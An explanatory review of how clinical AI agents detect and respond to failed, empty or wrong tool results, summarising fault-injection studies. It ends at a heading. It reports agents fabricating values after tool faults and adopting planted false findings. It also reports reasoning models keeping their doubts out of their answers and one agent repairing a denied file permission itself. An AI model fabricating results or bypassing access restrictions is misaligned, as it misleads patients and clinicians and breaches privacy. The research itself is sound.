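# Failed and empty tool results in clinical AI agents: detecting them, responding to them and testing the response

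## How a clinical agent uses tools, and the ways a result can fail

Clinical AI agents are programs that use a large language model to talk about health or work in patient records. Some answer patients' questions about symptoms and test results, and others help clinicians search a chart, calculate a risk score or draft an order. The agents call other software, known as tools, for jobs the model does badly or cannot do. A tool might read a chest X-ray, measure an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), check two drugs for interactions or search a hospital's records.

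Tools fail when a server goes down, a recording is too noisy to read, or a search returns another patient's blood test. In an ordinary program, a failed call either stops the program or runs code written to handle the failure. A language model can continue anyway, because it can produce a fluent and medically sensible sentence from almost any input, including an empty one. The builders of an agent therefore have to decide what the agent does after a tool fails, and the right choice depends on how the tool failed and how much of the failure appears in the model's input.

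*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes systems that only answer a medical question in one pass. To count as an agent, a system must do at least one other thing, such as calling tools, keeping a memory between steps or using intermediate results in later steps.

### The loop

An agent works in a loop, which is easiest to follow with a case. Palpitations are the feeling that the heart is fluttering, racing or pounding. They affect roughly 6 to 11% of people (Gibiino, Boccadoro and colleagues, 2026, *A Prospective Real-World Study Evaluating the Feasibility and Diagnostic Yield*), and the causes range from caffeine and stress to serious arrhythmias (disorders of the heart's rhythm). Palpitations often stop before a doctor can record anything, so some patients now take a 30-second ECG on a smartwatch while the feeling lasts. Suppose one of these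 patients asks an agent about the recording.

1. The patient writes that their heart has been fluttering since lunch, and asks whether the ECG from their watch is all right. The message joins the conversation so far.
2. The dialogue policy picks the next action. A dialogue policy is the rule that leads from the conversation so far to the agent's next move; engineers can write it by hand, or the model can learn it in training. Here it picks "classify the rhythm" over replying straight away.
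3. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software: `{"tool": "classify_rhythm", "recording": "watch_0412"}`. The format is JSON, plain text with named fields. Nothing has run yet.
4. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, reads the call, runs the classifier on the recording and collects whatever comes back.
5. The harness adds this tool result to the conversation, for instance `{"rhythm": "sinus rhythm"}`, the name for the heart's normal pattern.
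6. The policy picks again, now with the result in the conversation. It could call a second tool. Instead the model replies that the recording shows a regular rhythm, and that it covers only those thirty seconds.

Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, describes the same division of labour, in which the model emits the request and the harness carries it out and adds the outcome to the model's context for the next step. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *MEISSA*, provide notation for this process. At step *t*, the state *s*ₜ is the conversation so far, the action *a*ₜ is a tool call or a final answer, and the observation *o*ₜ₊₁ is what the tool returns. The policy π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) gives the probability of each action in that state. A run is the sequence (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁), (*s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂) and so on, until the agent answers or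 reaches a limit on steps. Chen and colleagues allow at most four consecutive tool calls.

*ECG-Agent* (Chung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system close to the palpitations case, with models trained to discuss ECGs with patients over several turns. The agent has seven actions. Three call a tool: one classifies the rhythm, one measures the intervals between the waves of the heartbeat, and one explains a classification. The other four are a direct reply, a reply to a follow-up question, a goodbye, and a "response fail" action for the turn after a tool returns something invalid, such as a null. Each agent turn consists of an action, a short written "thought", and then either the tool's output or the message to the patient.

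The language model in such a system works on text and has no access to the waveform, so all its information about this patient's heartbeat comes from the result in step 5. If that result fails, the conversation contains the patient's question but no information about the ECG, and the policy still has to select an action in step 6.

### What the tools return

Clinical tools differ a good deal in the form of their results, and the form affects how easily anyone can spot a bad one.

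Tools that read images and signals return labels, probabilities, measurements or, sometimes, free text. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), for example, describes a conversational agent for chest X-rays that identifies the user's diagnostic question and answers it from the structured output of its image tools. Chen and colleagues use a toolkit of eight chest X-ray tools, including a classifier that returns probabilities and a generator that returns a free-text report. Software can check that a probability lies between 0 and 1, but it can check much less in a free-text report.

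Calculators take a patient's values and return a score. Reference tools look up information, and the agent may not know which source they used. For example, the drug-interaction checker in *Experience Makes Skillful* (2026) uses a local table of interactions if there is one and can query public databases otherwise.

Record searches return entries from a patient's chart. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) describes ChatGPT for Healthcare, which reads authorised patient records from Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, and queries official drug references. Many record tools use FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. The test environment in *PhysicianBench* (2026) separates reading from writing, as is usual. A GET request searches for lab results, medications or notes and returns a bundle of entries.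 A POST request creates a new entry, such as a medication order, a referral or a message to the patient, and returns a copy of it as confirmation.

Tools of this last kind, which write as well as read, are now used outside test environments. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Amazon Connect Health now handles patients' phone calls on its own, including appointments and prescription requests. If a write fails, the patient may end up with no appointment or a duplicate one, whereas a failed search leaves the agent short of information.

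### Six kinds of failed result

| Kind of result | What comes back | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | A message that the call failed | The interaction checker times out while a patient on warfarin waits to hear about ibuprofen |
| Malformed output | Data that breaks the agreed format | A stroke-risk calculator's reply breaks off before the score |
| Null or inconclusive result | A valid format with no value in it, or the tool's report that it ran and could not reach a finding | An ECG reader returns null where the rhythm should be |
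| Partial result | Some of what the agent asked for | A search for potassium results returns the first page, and the dangerous value is on the second |
| Plausible but wrong result | A complete, well-formed answer that is false or belongs to another question | A search returns the kidney function of a different patient |
| Write with unknown outcome | No confirmation that the record did or did not change | A new prescription order times out, and it may already be in the chart |

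Explicit errors are the most familiar failures, but two such errors can need opposite responses. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a test suite that makes hospital-record tools fail on purpose. One of its faults is a 503, the code a web server sends when it is temporarily unavailable. In another, which they call interface drift, the tool rejects a search by `patient` because it now expects the field name `subject`. Retrying the same call a minute later may work after a 503, but it will fail every time if the field name is outdated.

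A null result contains no value, whereas an inconclusive result shows that the diagnostic tool ran but could not reach a conclusion. Apple, for instance, lists "inconclusive" among the possible results of its watch's ECG app, along with sinus rhythm, atrial fibrillation (the most common serious arrhythmia) and a low or high heart rate. The newer version of the app has a separate "poor recording" result for traces it could not classify, with advice on getting a better recording. The meta-analysis *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* found that about 15% of automated smartwatch readings for atrial fibrillation were inconclusive. A negative finding such as "no atrial fibrillation" is a value that a working tool has to produce, so neither a null nor an inconclusive result counts as one.

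In practice, a result can be both partial and wrong. If a medication list is missing one drug, it is incomplete, and an agent that relies on it will answer "what does this patient take?" incorrectly. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) introduces a feature that lets patients connect their own records. It warns that the connected information may be incomplete or out of date, and gives the example of a medication that is still listed after the patient has stopped taking it.

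Zhan and colleagues use three forms of plausible but wrong results, all of which can contain genuine data: an outdated measurement, records that belong to another patient, and a preliminary result that conflicts with the final one. None of these answers the question the agent asked, but an agent that checks only whether a value is believable, such as a potassium of 4.1, will accept them all.

A write outcome is unknown when the agent cannot tell from the message it receives whether the hospital's record has changed. Suppose the agent sends a prescription order and gets a timeout. In one version of this fault, Zhan and colleagues let the order go through and then suppress the confirmation. In the other, the order never reaches the record. The agent receives the same message both times. Resending the order creates a duplicate if the first one went through, but not resending leaves the patient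 without the drug if it didn't. The agent needs to check the record again to find out which happened.

These six kinds describe what a tool returns, regardless of who caused it, so they leave out mistakes the model makes with a good result. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), whose classification of agent failures is general and not clinical, distinguishes between a system failure, such as an unreachable server, an invalid call, where the agent omits inputs or sends badly formed ones, and a misinterpretation, where the tool works but the agent misreads its output. The table leaves out misinterpretations but includes invalid calls, because they usually return an explicit error, even though the agent has to correct them.

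### Loud and silent failures

Separately from the six kinds, failures differ in whether the model gets any sign that something went wrong. A loud failure returns an explicit error, while a silent failure returns something that looks like a valid result. Kraishan (2026) builds examples of both in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a study of general-purpose agents. In the loud examples, the model receives an error message caused by a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. In the silent ones, which Kraishan calls "quiet", the call succeeds, but the test software alters the result before the model receives it, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. The type and shape of the data stay the same.

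On the web, a silent failure typically arrives with status code 200, which means success. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines it as a response that looks successful but does not answer the request. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, sets three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the information is not good enough for the task, and neither the agent nor the user gets adequate notice of the shortfall. Under the third condition, a search that returns 20 of 60 lab values is partial but not silent if a field gives the total as 60. Without that field, the agent could reasonably treat the 20 values as the whole history. The audit calls it "silent amplification" when a fairly harmless limitation in a tool becomes a serious error because the agent reads partial output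 as complete evidence.

Explicit errors signal a failure, while plausible but wrong results give no sign of one. Malformed output is normally easy to detect because the harness cannot parse it, but if the harness passes the broken text straight to the model, it can become an unflagged partial result. An unconfirmed write shows that the call had a problem but not whether the record changed. Nulls are harder to classify because they often arrive in a valid format with no error attached. Software that looks only for errors will let them through, but they contain nothing that a careful reader could mistake for a finding.

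Some authors also use "loud" and "silent" to describe the agent's behaviour. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) calls a failure loud when the agent tells the user that the data is unavailable, and silent when the agent presents an invented answer. Separate terms for the tool and the agent are clearer, because a tool can return an explicit "permission denied" error and the agent may still give the user a confident number. Here, an agent's "honest failure" means telling the user that it could not obtain the result, and "fabrication" means stating as fact a value or finding that no valid tool result supports.

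### The palpitations case with a null

Return to the patient with the smartwatch ECG. Steps 1 to 4 go as before: the patient asks, the policy picks the rhythm classifier, the model writes the call and the harness runs it. This time the harness adds the following to the conversation:

```json
{
  "tool": "classify_rhythm",
  "recording": "watch_0412",
  "status": "completed",
  "rhythm": null
}
```

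The JSON is valid, and the status field reads "completed". There is no error message and no reason for the missing rhythm. Perhaps the watch sat loosely on the wrist, or the classifier met a rhythm outside its list, or a software fault emptied the field. The model now has to write something to a worried person, and one reply it could write is this:

> I've checked your ECG and no abnormality was found.

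Another is this:

> I couldn't get a reading from your ECG, so I can't tell you whether your heart rhythm is normal.

The first reply is a fabrication. The classifier found no abnormality only in the literal sense that it found nothing at all, but patients will understand the reply to mean that a test looked at their heart and came out normal. That is what "sinus rhythm" means, not null. The second reply honestly reports the failure and claims nothing about the patient's heart, because the tool result contains no information about it. The agent can then go on to what the patient should do next, such as taking another recording or seeing a doctor.

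## What agents do when a tool fails

In the palpitations case, the agent could respond to a null by inventing a normal result or by saying it had no reading. Researchers measure how often agents do each through fault injection, which means deliberately making a tool fail in a test and recording what the agent does next. Most of this evidence comes from general-purpose agents that query databases, search the web or do arithmetic.

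There is less evidence on clinical agents. When Zhan and colleagues broke hospital-record tools, agents without extra safeguards failed 32.2 to 67.8% of the time on tasks they could complete with working tools. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested agents that read medical images, but on only 20 cases.

A failure rate alone does not distinguish cases where the agent reports that it failed from cases where it makes up a result. A doctor who receives a made-up result has no reason to order the test again, as they could if the agent had reported the failure.

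### Fabrications and honest failures

For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Gün Kaynar, Boshen Yan and Carl Kingsford built RetryRealistic, a test environment that tells these outcomes apart. The environment has no clinical content. Agents work with real files, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line on 30 tasks, which need a minimum of two to seven tool calls depending on the task. In every faulted run, the test software makes one tool fail in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up on half of all retries, while the other six faults last for the whole run. Each task has a second route to the right answer.

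Four agents made 525 faulted runs each, or 2,100 in total. A separate model compared each final answer with the known correct one and graded it as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure. The "honest failure" grade is generous because it includes runs where the agent stated no result or never answered, as well as runs where it reported that the data was unavailable.

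| Agent | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| All four | 17.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost equally often, but when they did not get the right answer, Haiku fabricated one about half the time and DeepSeek about one time in six. A builder who compared only their success rates would miss this difference.

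The kind of fault made a larger difference still:

| Fault | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Command failed | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
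| Not found | 11.1 | 30.3 | 58.6 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

Agents rarely got past a denied permission, but they mostly ended those runs without giving a false answer. Among runs that missed the right answer, 63% of the partial-data runs were fabrications, compared with 16% of the permission-denied runs. The 38.3% figure for partial data is probably an underestimate, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for example when the tool had only one row to return.

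Fault type explains about 6% of the variance in fabrication and the model about 4%, so most of the variance comes from other factors. These figures support Kaynar and colleagues' conclusion that fault type matters more than the model, but "determines" is a strong word for how fault type affects the way an agent fails.

### Why partial data misleads agents

One of the fabrications was a revenue total. The tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the total for all rows. The correct total was $48,750. The agent added real numbers correctly but never confirmed that it had the whole table. An agent can make the same mistake if it reads only the first page of a patient's potassium results and reports the highest value there as the highest overall.

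Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data the first time it arrives, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on that data. On lasting faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried it once or never. These rates don't fit the alternative explanation that agents fabricate when many retries have filled the conversation with errors and they are running out of steps.

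Part of that gap comes from the mix of faults, since a partial result never visibly fails and so always falls in the low-retry group. Runs with partial or malformed results give more direct evidence. In 554 of the 609 runs where one of these faults occurred, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call more often would have helped.

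A permission error, by contrast, contains no data, so the agent has nothing to add up and the message is hard to mistake for an answer. RetryRealistic normally stops agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted that block, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a permission error rose from 9.7% to 81.9% because the model repaired the access problem itself. The test counts that as a recovery, but in a hospital the chart may be closed to the agent for a good reason, and opening it anyway would be a privacy breach.

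The fault types differ in more than the content they return, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they changed only that content. They kept the tool, the moment of failure and its persistence the same. Each agent did 27 tasks three times with each kind of result.

| What the tool returned | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2 | 22.8 | 42.0 |
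| A valid but empty result | 19.8 | 24.7 | 55.6 |
| A message that the data is unavailable | 16.0 | 23.5 | 60.5 |

Partial data led to more than twice as many fabrications as the denial did. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate was 25% with partial data and 0% with the denial. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, fabricated almost as often with the denial (33%) as with partial data (37%), so an explicit message gave it little protection. The empty result, which most closely matches the null from the ECG classifier, led to a fabrication in about one run in five.

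Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, looked more closely at empty and unreadable results. Their test is also general, but one of its 16 fictional subject areas is medical results, where the agent might be asked for a patient's latest haemoglobin value. The agent has to call a tool, but the tool always returns something unusable, and the agent has no other way to get the value. The main model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool result could not support or blamed the missing value on an invented policy or limitation.

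When the tool result carried an error status, none of the responses were dishonest under the study's standard prompt. When it carried a success status and no usable value, the rate depended on what filled the gap:

- 45.3% when the tool replaced the value with a "redacted" placeholder
- 23.3% when it returned garbled characters
- 18.6% when the information was out of date or had expired
- 8.1% when the result was empty
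- 3.5% when the response broke off before the value

In the figure for redacted values, Sethi and colleagues also count a reply as a fabrication when it repeats the placeholder as though it were the value. A patient would find that reply strange but would not mistake the placeholder for a haemoglobin level.

The 3.5% for truncated responses is probably so much lower than the 38.3% for partial data in RetryRealistic because the data was cut off in different places. When a response ends before the haemoglobin value, the gap is obvious, but an agent can still calculate a total from half a table of revenue. Agents went wrong most when the faulty result left them something that could pass for an answer.

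### Noticing a failure

An agent that gives a final answer after a tool fault may have missed the fault or noticed it and answered anyway, so Kraishan measured noticing separately. Six general-purpose models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking, vehicle control and share trading, for a total of 1,920 trials. The test software was set to inject one fault in four out of five trials and none in the rest. The fault was a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a silently altered value. A separate model read what the agent wrote after the affected call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

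Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud failures and 58.8% of the silent ones. The three loud faults call for different responses, but agents noticed them at nearly the same rate, between 91.2 and 91.6%. An agent can read an error message without knowing anything about the task, but to spot an altered value it has to compare the value with something else, such as a car's fuel level with the capacity of its tank.

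Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded, so some of the reports behind the 58.8% figure for altered values would presumably have appeared with no fault at all. If agents would have raised the same false alarms regardless, the altered value prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the trials that would otherwise have passed without comment, and an explicit error did so in about 88%. This correction is rough, but it shows why a detection rate means little without a fault-free comparison. Clinicians will soon ignore warnings from an agent that questions a quarter of all good lab results.

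Kraishan also checked whether each run left the simulated environment in the same final state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time, and runs with a silently altered value matched 60.4% of the time, a difference within ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. Silent failures appear almost harmless on this measure because it compares what the agent changed, not what it told the user. For example, if an agent misreports a blood test to a patient, the hospital record doesn't change.

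### Wrong results that replace right answers

An agent that repeats a wrong tool result may have no better information. People give agents search tools because a model's memory is incomplete and goes out of date. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the cases where the model could have answered correctly without the tool.

The researchers tested 14 models with three non-clinical tools: a web search for factual questions, a sub-agent (a second language model) that summarised documents for the first, and a code executor that ran the agent's own code for arithmetic problems. They planted plausible errors in the tool results, such as the name of a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The adoption rate is how often the error reached the final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model had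 answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results. Models repeated absurd errors less often. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, models still repeated it in their final answer in 12.6% of cases.

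Stronger models did somewhat better. On a subset of 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 48.9% to 59.3% and override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%.

The sub-agent result is closely relevant to clinical agents, which may ask a second model to summarise a long chart and then answer from the summary. In a follow-up test, the sub-agent wrote a reading report on a long document, and the researchers altered one decisive sentence in it. In 94.7% of cases, the main agent gave the answer that the false sentence supported.

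Most clinical tools return information that a model can't supply itself. A model may know the usual dose of warfarin, but it can't know a particular patient's potassium level. The override rate is therefore more informative for reference tools, such as drug-interaction checkers, than for record searches. When a tool returns a patient's own results, the agent can only judge whether the value fits the rest of the chart.

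Agents rarely told users that a tool's result might be wrong. Across the search and code tests, Yang and colleagues found a warning about the tool's reliability in 4.2% of the answers that contained a planted error. One model, Muse Glimmer 30B, wrote most of these warnings, and without it the figure falls to 1.5%. Sethi and colleagues looked for answers that gave a doubtful value with a caveat and found one in 5,111 responses.

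### Whether reasoning helps

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and in RetryRealistic this reduced fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without written reasoning, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% on partial data, while the rate of correct answers stayed at 45.5%. Writing out the reasoning gives the agent a chance to identify a result that looks incomplete before using it.

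Kraishan's comparison of reasoning models with "instruct" models from the same family, which follow instructions without a separate reasoning phase, points the other way. The reasoning models noticed fewer failures, by 9.3 percentage points on average, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. The two groups recovered about equally well. The gap in noticing was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and only the Qwen result is solid. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran, which makes that pair harder to compare.

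One possible explanation is that the two studies measure different things. Kraishan's study can count a problem as noticed only if the agent mentions it, and a reasoning model's doubts can appear in its reasoning but not in its answer. In runs where two Qwen models tested by Yang and colleagues gave a planted wrong number as their final answer to an arithmetic problem, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict 87.9 to 96.0% of the time. In most of those runs, it had also mentioned the correct value. Still, the reasoning versions of both Qwen models adopted fewer plausible errors than the ordinary versions with all three tools.

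Reasoning seems to make the agent's final answer somewhat more reliable, but no more likely to tell the user that something went wrong. A reviewer can't assume that a clinical agent told the patient about a doubt that appears in its reasoning log.

### A false finding about a medical image

In a pilot, Roy and colleagues tested the override question on clinical material. They gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images from a public collection. Each model first answered from the image alone. It could then call an image-analysis tool, which the researchers had programmed to return the opposite of the truth, and it answered again. The researchers counted how many correct first answers changed to wrong ones. In a separate condition, the same false claim appeared in the conversation as a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

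| Model | Correct first answers | Abandoned after the tool's false finding | Abandoned after the "radiologist's" false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 16 (88.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (42.9%) | 12 (85.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20.0%) | 13 (86.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (7.7%) | 10 (76.9%) |

The tool column may overstate how well stronger models resist a bad tool, because the study counts a model as resisting even when it never called the tool and so never saw the false finding. Claude Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases. When only those 8 are counted, the rate at which it failed to resist rises from 20.0% to 37.5%.

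Claude Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong. This protects it from a faulty tool, but it also means a working tool would rarely have corrected it, and it was wrong without the tool in 5 of the 18 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, which abandoned most of its correct answers, had started with the highest accuracy of the four models.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge a confound in the comparison with the radiologist. The tool's finding came as structured data after the model called the tool, while the radiologist's claim came as unrequested prose. The models may have deferred to the human expert, or to anything the user wrote in the conversation. Yang and colleagues found a large difference in the opposite direction for arithmetic. Six models adopted a wrong number in 40.2% of cases when it came from the code executor and in 1.8% when it came from the user.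 The way a false claim arrives evidently matters, but neither study shows which route is more persuasive in general.

The study is also small and stopped before reaching its planned 251 cases. The four models come from one company and ran with different reasoning settings. The tool was a program that negated the right answer, whereas a real classifier would make different kinds of errors. Roy and colleagues estimate the uncertainty at roughly 20 percentage points either way, so the 7.7% for Claude Opus 5, which represents a single case, is weak evidence of its true error rate.

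When the models switched to the wrong answer, their explanations almost never mentioned a disagreement and usually cited the image as the reason. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first described normally curved diaphragms and no sign of over-inflated lungs. After the false claim from the "radiologist", it described over-inflated lungs and flattened diaphragms. A clinician who read only the second explanation would have seen a confident reading of the X-ray. Another language model labelled these explanations and no human checked the labels, so the exact frequencies are uncertain.

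### Instructions and answer checks

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, and all five of these research teams tried it. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. The fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. Nearly all of the improvement came on faults with an explicit error. After a denied permission, for instance, the rate fell from 15% to 6%. On partial data it went from 38% to 40%; agents can't apply the rule if they haven't noticed that data is missing.

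Kraishan asked one pair of Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. Their detection of silent failures barely changed, going from 60.6 to 59.6%. More specific instructions worked better. Yang and colleagues told agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and the rate at which the agents adopted planted errors fell from 75.4 to 70.0% for search and from 40.2 to 30.4% for the code executor. Roy and colleagues told models to verify automated findings against the image. The share of correct answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned fell from 83.3 to 50.0%, but there were so few cases that the drop could be due to chance. Telling a model to check seems to help only if it has something to check against, such as the image or a second source.

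Software can also check the answer before it reaches the user. The Monitor in RetryRealistic uses a second, stronger language model to supervise the agent once an error has appeared, and code to check the final answer. The code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool result. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate it. For sums, averages and counts, the code repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. After a rejection, the agent gets one chance to revise.

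Code does most of the checking because an earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, performed badly. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones.

With the full Monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3 to 10.8%. The version that checked the final answer with code alone had 54.7% correct answers and 13.4% fabrications. These gains mostly disappeared on partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3 to 32.1% with the full Monitor and were 40.7% with the code-only version. A total computed from half the rows matches the rows the agent received, so it passes the check. Such a check would also pass "the highest potassium was 4.9" if a reading of 6.8 was on a page the agent never fetched.

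To catch that error, the software has to test whether the tool's response is complete before the agent uses it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes a harness that does this for search counts and withholds any count that fails a consistency check.

### From test environments to clinics

Agents handle explicit errors better than plausible bad data. Kaynar and colleagues, Kraishan, and Sethi and colleagues all found this, with different models, tasks and definitions of failure. It is the most transferable finding because the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject matter. A truncated list of lab results gives an agent no more warning than a truncated list of sales. Builders of clinical agents should expect the same pattern until tests on their own agents show otherwise.

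These rates don't show how often agents would give false answers in clinical use, because the researchers chose how often each fault occurred, and none of these studies measured how often clinical tools fail in each way. The frequency of failures matters as much as the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent fabricates after 38% of partial results. If a record search returns partial data once in a thousand calls, the agent gives about four false answers in every ten thousand calls. If the search returns partial data once in twenty calls, the agent gives about one false answer in every fifty calls.

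Rates also depend on the whole system, not just the model. Sethi and colleagues ran one model with the stock prompts of two popular agent frameworks, and its rate of dishonest responses was 13.4% with LlamaIndex and 24.7% with CrewAI. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) likewise links fabricated tool use to a specific harness design. Most of the models in these tests were small or already superseded by December 2026, so the strongest current models may well do better, but the results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 are a reason to test that rather than assume it.

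A high adoption rate also doesn't prove that an agent ignored good evidence. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in simulated shop and airline records and checked when the agent received information that contradicted them. In 44 runs the agent relied on the planted error and also saw the contradicting information. The information arrived before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of those runs, and it came too late in the other 27. In such late cases, a clinical agent would need to fetch the confirming record earlier, and warning it to be more sceptical would do little.

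Clinical agents may do better than the tested ones, for example because they have a narrower set of tasks or a clinician reviews each answer. They may also do worse, because a wrong clinical value can be harder to detect. An altered fuel level can exceed the tank's capacity, but a potassium of 4.1 is believable for nearly any patient. None of these experiments followed an answer to a real patient or clinician, so they count false statements but don't measure how many would have led to harm.

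## How a silent or wrong fallback can harm a patient

An agent's false statement can harm a patient only when someone acts on it or decides because of it not to act. Suppose the classifier returned null for the patient with the smartwatch ECG because the heart was in atrial fibrillation and the recording was too noisy to read. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke. Doctors can lower that risk with anticoagulant drugs, but only if they know the patient has the condition. A patient who reads "no abnormality was found" has no reason to take a second recording or mention the fluttering to a doctor. If the agent had reported the failed reading, the patient could have spent thirty seconds taking another. The false reply could leave the atrial fibrillation untreated and the risk of stroke higher than it needs to be.

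### Other routes to harm

False reassurance is the most obvious danger, but a failed result can also lead to a wrong dose or treatment, a delay, or an unnecessary referral.

A small fault in a tool can produce a wrong dose that looks normal. Dexamethasone is far stronger per milligram than hydrocortisone, so doctors who switch a patient from one to the other have to convert the dose. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, had GPT-5.5 write the code for 55 medical calculators, including a steroid converter. The converter checked whether the drug's name contained "cortisone" before it checked for "hydrocortisone", so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker drug. It returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of 6.03 mg, and a patient given that dose would get about a fifth less steroid than intended.

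An empty result can also lead to the wrong treatment. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an alert suggested an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't already taking one. The alert software relied on a separate service to identify which drugs were antiplatelets. After a server restart, a database fault made that service return an empty list. The software then treated every patient as taking no antiplatelet drug, and the alert appeared for people who already had a prescription. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, estimated that the fault caused 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days. A doctor who followed the alert without checking the medication list could have duplicated a prescription for a drug that makes patients bleed more easily. An agent that reads a null from an ECG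 classifier as a normal rhythm makes the same mistake as the alert software.

An agent can delay a patient's care without making a false medical claim. Suppose a man tells an agent he has seen blood in his urine, which can be an early sign of bladder cancer, and the agent requests a urology referral. The request times out and never reaches his record, but the agent tells him the referral is on its way. He may wait weeks for a call before asking about it. If the agent had told him it couldn't confirm the referral, he could have phoned the clinic that day.

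Needless referral is the mildest of these harms, and the one a cautious agent is most likely to cause. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, the consumer health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on the case of a 24-year-old man who has had a sore throat for three days and has a slight temperature. He can eat and drink, his strep test is negative and his white cell count is normal, so he can safely stay at home. ChatGPT Health recommended staying at home all 16 times when it was given the test results, but in 13 of 16 responses without them it recommended seeing a doctor sooner than he needed to.

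That advice is defensible if the agent has only the symptoms. But if the results are missing because a record search failed, and the agent doesn't say so, the patient won't know that he could settle the question by reading out the result on his phone.

### What a model can do without its tool

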